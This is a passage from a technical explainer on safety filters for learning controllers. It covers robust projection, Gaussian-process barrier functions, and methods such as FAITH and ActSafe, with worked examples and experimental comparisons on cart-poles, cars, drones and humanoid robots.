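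| Pendulum, older | 5 to 9 | 0.56% | 0–50% | 0.25–0.96 |
| Pendulum, new | 10 | 0.04% | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 |
| Cart-pole, older | 5 or 7 | 7.15% | 0–80% | 0.41–9.05 |
| Cart-pole, new | 15 | 0.75% | 46–96% | 0.27–1.68 |
| Drone, older | 4 or 5 | 0.65% | 0–39% | 4.7–37.2 |
| Drone, new | 9 | 0.42% | 81–100% | 10.0–25.8 |

The new filter intervened more often and still found solutions more often. The certainty constraint may explain its better safety, but the planning horizon could also explain much of the improvement. The new filter planned about twice as far ahead as the older one on the cart-pole and the drone, where its safety advantage was greatest. On the pendulum, the horizons were closer in length and the advantage was smaller. Frauenknecht and colleagues also tuned their own filter for these tasks but kept the older filter's published settings, even though some of the tasks had changed.

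Even on the pendulum, the new filter could compute at most 25 actions per second, while the drone in the 2024 experiments received new sensor readings 50 times per second. The two filters use different numerical solvers, so the table does not show which formulation is inherently faster.

### A learned filter that avoids uncertain regions

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) does the planning during training. Like a safety layer, its filter makes a one-step projection onto the actions that satisfy wᵀa ≥ b. But w and b come from a network trained by reinforcement learning on long simulated trajectories, so the constraint can account for what happens many steps later.

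The network outputs a vector u of length between 0 and 1. The direction of u gives w, and its length sets how restrictive the constraint is:

w = u/‖u‖, b = (2‖u‖ − 1)(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

Suppose an action has two components, each between −1 and 1. The output u = (0.3, 0.4) gives w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, which permits half of the actions. The output (0.54, 0.72) has the same direction but gives b = 1.12, which permits only actions near (1, 1). Because the length of u is always less than 1, some actions remain available, though they may not be safe.

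The simulated trajectories come from a probabilistic ensemble. The network receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the system is safe and the model's uncertainty is low enough. Entering an unsafe state or an uncertain region ends the trajectory with a penalty, which is 100 if the discount factor is 0.99. A further penalty on the length of u discourages unnecessary restrictions. The program then trains the policy on the real task with the filter active, adds the new data to the log, and retrains the ensemble, so the region where the members agree can grow.

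Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a cart-pole with its goal near a limit and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six action components. Averaged over ten random seeds, the method had at most 1% as many failures during training as each of three other methods. On the cart-pole, no seed had more than one failure. The method's return was the highest of the safe learning methods on the cart-pole and similar to the best of them on the walker, but a method with no safety mechanism had a higher return on both tasks. The return of Eisele and colleagues' method stopped improving on the walker, and they suggest that the method has difficulty expanding the region of certainty when the state has many variables.

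Part of the reduction in failures probably comes from learning in simulation, where failures don't count. One of the other methods also learns a constraint of the form wᵀa ≥ b, but it learns from interaction with the task, so it has to fail there first. The method with no safety mechanism already used an ensemble to avoid unreliable simulated data but had far more failures, so restricting the model's training data to certain regions was not enough to keep the policy safe.

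In the cart-pole ablations, learning w and b directly did not produce a reliable filter, removing the penalty on restrictive constraints lowered the return, and removing the extra training near failures increased the number of failures. None of the ablations removed only the requirement to stay in certain regions, so they do not show how many failures that requirement prevents.

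## Robust projection and states where no action can be certified

An ensemble protects only against errors that lie between its members' estimates. Robust projection instead finds the closest action that satisfies the limit for every sensitivity in a stated set.

### A margin that grows with the action

Leaving aside drift and curvature, the prediction error at an action a is (g − ĝ)ᵀa. This error doubles when the action doubles and is zero when the action is zero, so a constant margin wide enough for large actions is wider than necessary for small ones.

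Suppose an engineer knows only that the true sensitivity lies within a distance r of the estimate. The error is then largest when g − ĝ has length r and points in the same direction as a, which makes it r‖a‖. The layer can therefore require

c̄(s) + ĝ(s)ᵀa + r‖a‖ ≤ C.

An action satisfies this constraint exactly when it is safe for every sensitivity in the set. If the headroom is positive and the proposal μ needs a correction, the closest such action is

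a* = (1 − λr/‖μ − λĝ‖)(μ − λĝ)

for some positive number λ. Raising λ lowers the worst-case signal, so a computer can find the right value by bisection. With r = 0, the formula becomes the earlier one-line solution.

In the ball example, the signal is 0.5, the limit is 1, the estimate is (0.6, 0.8) and the policy proposes (1, 1). With r = 0.3, λ is about 0.794 and the corrected action is about (0.328, 0.229):

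- Predicted next signal: 0.5 + 0.197 + 0.183 = 0.880
- Allowance for error: 0.3 × 0.400 = 0.120
- Worst-case next signal: 1.000
- Next signal if the true sensitivity is (0.9, 0.8): 0.978

The layer moves the proposal by 1.02 instead of 0.90. The constant margin of 0.117 needed almost the same correction, but with that margin the signal would still exceed the limit by 0.013 under the worst sensitivity in the set. Robust projection also covers the sensitivity (0.6, 1.1), for which the three-member ensemble failed. It leaves the gentle proposal (0.3, 0.2) unchanged, because the predicted signal of 0.84 plus an allowance of 0.11 stays below 1. The constant worst-case margin of 0.42 would require a correction.

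The table shows how the result changes with r.

| r | Corrected action | Size of correction | Next signal if the estimate is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.460, 0.280) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | (0.328, 0.229) | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | (0.254, 0.194) | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | (0.208, 0.168) | 1.15 | 0.76 |

The correction grows slowly because a smaller action needs a smaller allowance. But the constraint covers only errors in the sensitivity. To cover drift and curvature as well, an engineer has to add a constant for the largest drift error and ½L‖a‖² for the curvature.

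### Ellipsoids and second-order cone programs

A log usually determines some combinations of the sensitivities better than others. An ellipsoid can describe this:

(g − ĝ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(g − ĝ) ≤ κ².

The matrix Σ sets the ellipsoid's shape, and κ sets its size. The largest error at an action a is κ√(aᵀΣa), which replaces r‖a‖ in the constraint.

In the heater example, the engineer could determine from the log that the two sensitivities add up to 1.4, but not how much each contributes. The estimated sensitivities were (1, 0.4) and the true ones were (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the engineer uses a very thin ellipsoid that extends 0.6 from the estimate in the direction (1, −1) and almost nowhere else. With a headroom of 0.5, robust projection changes the proposal (1, 1) to about (0.357, 0.357), and the temperature rises by almost exactly 0.5. With a round set of r = 0.6, the projected action is (0.14, 0.34) and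 the temperature rises by only 0.36, because the round set also allows for errors in the sum, which the log data already rule out.

Moving terms to the other side gives

κ‖Σ^(1/2)a‖ ≤ C − c̄(s) − ĝ(s)ᵀa.

The left side is the length of a vector and the right side is a number, and both the vector and the number depend linearly on the action. The points (x, t) with ‖x‖ ≤ t form a cone, so mathematicians call a problem with such constraints a second-order cone program. The permitted set is convex, so any local minimum a solver finds is also the global one, but there is generally no closed-form solution.

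### How data set the ellipsoid

For a single state, a short formula shows how each logged action shrinks the ellipsoid. Suppose that each component of the sensitivity has a standard deviation of σ₀ before any data arrive, and each measurement contains noise with a standard deviation of σₙ. After the actions a₁, …, a_N,

Σ⁻¹ = I/σ₀² + (a₁a₁ᵀ + … + a_Na_Nᵀ)/σₙ².

With σ₀ = 1, σₙ = 0.1 and ten logged actions all equal to (1, 1), the standard deviation falls to 0.022 in the direction (1, 1) but stays at 1 in the direction (1, −1).

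Gaussian process regression extends this to many states. It predicts an unknown function's mean and standard deviation at every point, using a function called a kernel to determine how much a measurement in one state affects the prediction in another. Far from the data, the standard deviation returns to its initial value, so the ellipsoid is larger there.

Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, use this method to correct an engineer's model of how fast a barrier function h changes. They choose a kernel that makes the predicted mean linear in the action and the variance quadratic:

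σ²(x, a) = (1, a)ᵀ Σ(x) (1, a).

The 1 corresponds to the drift, so the ellipsoid covers errors in both the drift and the sensitivity together. The filter requires the barrier rule to hold even if ḣ is β standard deviations below its predicted mean. The kernel makes this a second-order cone program.

### When no action can be certified

A robust constraint may have no solution. Suppose that the signal is already over the limit by d, that there is no drift, and that actions can be as large as necessary. The dot product ĝᵀa is never below −‖ĝ‖‖a‖, so an action can lower the worst-case signal by at most (‖ĝ‖ − r)‖a‖. Bringing the signal back to the limit therefore requires

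‖ĝ‖ > r and ‖a‖ ≥ d/(‖ĝ‖ − r).

An action of this length in the direction −ĝ is enough. If r is larger than ‖ĝ‖, the set includes sensitivities that point in opposite directions, so no action is guaranteed to lower the signal.

With a signal of 1.2, a limit of 1 and an estimate of length 1, the shortest certifiable action has length 0.29 for r = 0.3 and length 2 for r = 0.9. If each component of the action must lie between −1 and 1, no action can be certified for r = 0.9. The action with the lowest worst-case signal, about (−0.89, −1), still reaches 1.07.

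The same condition applies to the earlier coasting vehicle, which was still within its limit. There, d is the amount by which drift could take it over the limit.

For ellipsoids, Castañeda and colleagues prove that the constraint has a solution if, in some direction of action, the estimated effect on h grows faster than β times its standard deviation. For the round set, this condition is ‖ĝ‖ > r. In the heater example, turning both heaters down together is such a direction, so the layer can always do that, even though its estimates of each heater's separate effect are very uncertain.

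They also give an exact condition, which shows that a solution can exist without such a direction. In the round case, this requires some headroom H, and every certifiable action then has norm at most H/(r − ‖ĝ‖), so the layer can approve small actions but not large ones. The first condition does not guarantee a solution when motors have limits, because its proof allows actions of any size.

### The cruise-control experiment

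Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car with a target speed of 24 meters per second, following another car moving at 14. The gap must be at least the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds. The engineer's model had half the true mass and half the true rolling resistance. These two errors cancel when the car coasts, so the entire error was in the sensitivity, and the model predicted twice the true effect of the brakes. A barrier filter that treated this model as exact violated the constraint after about seven seconds.

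They used that failed run as the first data for the Gaussian process. In each later episode, they ran the robust filter until its constraint had no solution, then added the new data and started the next episode. The filter always ran out of certifiable actions before the car became unsafe. After seven episodes and 189 measurements, the filter kept the car safe for the whole drive and closely matched a controller that used the true model. Each decision took 7.4 ± 4.2 milliseconds on a laptop.

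This is a favorable test, because the action has only one component and a single unknown factor explains the whole error. The test also stops an episode when the filter has no solution, which is possible only in simulation because a car on a road would still be moving.

### What the probability statement assumes

The filter's stated confidence is 95%. This figure relies on a theorem that gives a value of β for which the error stays within β standard deviations everywhere at once, with the chosen probability. The theorem assumes that:

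- the unknown function belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a family of functions that the kernel can build;
- the engineer knows an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm, which measures roughly how sharply it varies;
- the measurement noise has a mean of zero and a known maximum;
- the actions come from a bounded set.

The controller also needs a barrier function that is valid for the real system. Data cannot confirm the limit on the norm, because a function can always have a sharp peak between two measurements.

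The theorem's β is also very large. With 189 measurements, 95% confidence and an information gain of 1 (a measure of how much the data could reveal), β is at least 410. Few learned sensitivities are as large as 410 times their standard deviation. The paper reports the confidence level of its experiment but not the β, and if it used a much smaller β, the 95% confidence level does not follow from the theorem.

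Replacing the proven β with a convenient one can cause violations even when the other assumptions hold. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested *SafeOpt*, which tunes a system by trying only settings it classifies as safe. With a common shortcut for β, 2,862 of 10,000 runs on 100 random functions from the right RKHS had a violation. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) adds that an invalid limit on the norm also leads to significant violations.

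Later work has reduced the multiplier. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) uses a bound for normally distributed noise. With one state variable, the same confidence and information gain, and a noise standard deviation of 1, the multiplier is the norm limit plus about 3.2. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) derives tighter bounds for noise with a known maximum. The choice of bound affects a controller's performance as well as its safety. In a simulated control task in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), the controller that used a bound from 2013 had the lowest success rate of those compared.

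### Slack, backup controllers and the least unsafe action

If no action satisfies the constraint, the projection has no answer, but the motors still need a command.

One option is to allow a constraint violation of ξ and penalize it. Kushwaha and Biron used a penalty proportional to ξ², which allows some violation even when a safe action exists. A penalty of λξ avoids this if λ is large enough. In the original ball example, minimizing ‖a − μ‖² + λξ removes the whole predicted excess of 0.9 when λ is at least 1.8. With λ = 1, the layer moves the action by 0.5 and leaves an excess of 0.4.

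As λ grows, the solution approaches the least unsafe action, which has the lowest predicted violation. Under the robust constraint, that action can be a poor choice. If r is larger than ‖ĝ‖, the zero action has the lowest worst-case signal, so a coasting vehicle would not brake even though braking is better under the best estimate. An engineer might then drop the allowance r‖a‖ and choose the action using the estimate alone.

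A backup controller, such as an emergency brake, can act without the learned model when the model is least certain, but it has to take over while it can still succeed. The spaceship in the earlier example had to start braking at 0.45 to stop before its limit of 0.95, so a backup that waits for the projection to fail at 0.9 would act too late. Someone also has to establish which states the backup works from. Capone and colleagues see the need for such a controller as a considerable drawback of earlier methods.

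### FAITH: a learned filter for unavoidable harm

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a network to choose the least unsafe action when no safe one exists. A second network, Q(s, a), estimates the worst harm that will occur after action a if the system then does its best to limit harm. Values of zero or less mean safe. The filter network learns to minimize

‖a − μ‖² + λ[Q(s, a) + δ]⁺,

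where δ is a margin. If some action has Q + δ ≤ 0, this approximates a projection. If none does, the second term is always active and a large λ favors the action with the lowest Q.

The chosen action's Q exceeds the lowest possible Q by at most D²/λ, where D is the greatest distance between two available actions. This holds because the chosen action's objective value is no higher than that of the action with the lowest Q, and their distances to μ can change the difference by at most D². For actions with two components between −1 and 1, D² is 8, so λ = 100 keeps the predicted harm within 0.08 of the minimum. For 29 such components, D² is 116 and the same accuracy needs λ = 1,450. The bound applies to predicted harm and does not account for errors in Q.

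The simplest test used an object on a line that has to stay within 1 unit of the center, with a limit on its acceleration. The reward is highest outside the permitted range, so the policy constantly pushes the object toward the boundary. Of 4,096 test episodes, 350 started with the object too close to the boundary and moving too fast to stop in time. The table shows the effect of the penalty. Harm is how far the object went beyond the boundary, averaged over those 350 episodes.

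| Controller | Safe episodes when safety was possible | Average peak harm when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimal controller | 100% | 0.150 |
| FAITH, quarter penalty | 0.01% | 0.331 |
| FAITH, half penalty | 99.99% | 0.161 |
| FAITH, standard penalty | 100% | 0.150 |
| FAITH, double penalty | 100% | 0.150 |

The jump between a quarter and a half of the standard penalty fits the threshold in the ball example. Doubling the penalty lowered the return only slightly, from −220.6 to −221.4, so an engineer who is unsure should err on the high side. The results also depended on Q's training data, which included episodes that followed a policy designed only to limit harm. Without these episodes, the share of safe episodes fell to 84% on average and varied widely between runs.

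The largest test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to keep its whole body out of an area reserved for people. The robot walked in both tasks, and in one it was also pushed at the start. The comparison filter applies a barrier rule to a simple model in which the robot can change its velocity instantly. A lower gain makes that filter more cautious. Peak intrusion is averaged over the episodes in which every method failed.

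| Method | Walking, safe | Walking, return | Pushed, safe | Pushed, return | Pushed, peak intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 |
| Barrier filter, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 | 0.165 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 |

In the walking task, FAITH was as safe as the cautious barrier filter and earned about the same return as the less cautious one. After a strong push, the robot using FAITH gave up its balance and fell away from the people, which explains the low return in that case. FAITH's advantage over the cautious barrier filter after a push is less certain. The difference in safe episodes is under one percentage point in 4,096 trials, and intrusion depths varied far more within each method (a standard deviation of 0.184 for FAITH) than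 between them. FAITH's policy also trained with its filter in place, while the barrier filter corrected a policy trained without one.

None of these tests includes a separate backup controller, so they do not show which fallback is best. Zhang and colleagues give no formal guarantee, and they report no safety statistics for their demonstrations on a real humanoid.

### Why caution slows learning

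A robust layer restricts the actions that could reduce its own uncertainty. Suppose an action has one component, the true and estimated sensitivities are both 1, and the headroom is 0.5. With r = 0.9, the largest permitted action is 0.5/1.9, or about 0.26, compared with 0.5 without the allowance. The information in a measurement grows with the square of the action, by the formula for Σ, so a step at the robust limit provides only 28% as much information as a step at the limit without the allowance.

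Safety filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, according to As, Sukhija and colleagues, whose method appears below. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by contrast, proves that a policy trained and used with a perfect filter can achieve as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy. The theorem does not cover a robust layer with a large r, because such a layer also blocks many safe actions. A perfect filter blocks an action only if it would take the system out of the largest region in which the system can remain safe.

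The theorem also assumes that the policy trains with the filter in place. In FAITH's results on a task that rewards a simulated car for driving in a circle, the return was 19.2 with such training and 9.0 without it.

### Measuring the brakes before they are needed

A policy that pursues its task collects data on the actions the task requires, and these may not include the action that would keep the system safe. For example, a car that holds a nearly constant wheel force until it catches up with the car ahead has little data on how it responds to braking.

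The controller in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) therefore checks at every step whether some direction still satisfies the condition for a certifiable action. If the condition is close to failing, the controller briefly acts in the safest known direction and adds the resulting measurement to its data, even when the system is far from the safety limit. The paper proves that the system stays in the safe set with the chosen probability, provided a safe direction is available at the start and no new measurement cancels it. The proof again allows actions of any size.

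In the same cruise-control simulation, the car started with no data and stayed safe by taking deliberate measurements, though it occasionally tapped the brakes while the road ahead was still clear. Without these measurements, the constraint soon had no solution and the car broke the limit. When the car started with good data on braking, it didn't need the extra taps.

Capone and colleagues' method accounts for limits on the actions and needs no initial model. If no action satisfies the constraint, the controller explores until one does, which must happen before the system reaches the boundary. The time available depends on how fast h can fall. If h is 0.5 and can fall by at most 2 per second, the controller has at least a quarter of a second, so if it needs 100 measurements, it must take 400 per second to be sure of finishing in time. The guarantee requires a sufficiently high measurement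 rate, a known limit on the system's speed, and an action in every state that satisfies the barrier rule with a margin.

### ActSafe: exploring within a pessimistic safe set

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) gathers data over whole episodes, starting with at least one policy known to be safe. The algorithm permits a policy only if the policy's expected total cost stays within a limit under every model consistent with the data. Among the permitted policies, it picks the one that visits the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. The new data rule out some models, which makes more policies permissible. After a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm switches to maximizing the reward.

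For Gaussian process models, they prove that every episode's policy respects the limit with high probability and that the final policy is nearly the best one within reach. The number of episodes in the proof grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64. The guarantee therefore gives little help in planning a long experiment.

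ActSafe, using Gaussian processes, incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration on a pendulum and a cart-pole. A version that planned with only the mean model and a method that explored without a safety constraint both incurred costs, but they reached higher final rewards than ActSafe.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. On three navigation tasks with ten random seeds each, ActSafe had far fewer violations than three other safe learning methods, and its return was slightly below that of LAMBDA, the best of the three. When the robot was rewarded only for completing the task, ActSafe achieved a much higher return than a variant that did not seek out uncertainty, and it exceeded the cost limit only once.

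Before these tests, every method ran 200,000 warm-up steps without a penalty for unsafe behavior. These steps were less than 5% of the data, but a real robot would need a protected environment or a simulator for them. The limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode, so a policy can satisfy it and still take some unsafe steps. A safety layer would need a version that checks every step.

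ActSafe also returns the system to its starting state after each episode, which is often impossible outside a laboratory. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Its controller follows only plans that would end in a known safe set under every plausible model, and it aims for a state that would be informative under at least one of them. Reaching that state provides the intended measurement, and ending up elsewhere also provides useful data because it shows that the model behind the plan was wrong.

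They prove that this process learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time, subject to noise, and they demonstrate it on car racing and drone navigation. The guarantee covers only policies that the controller can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. If every path from cautious driving to a faster but still safe style passes through unsafe driving, the controller will never reach the faster style.
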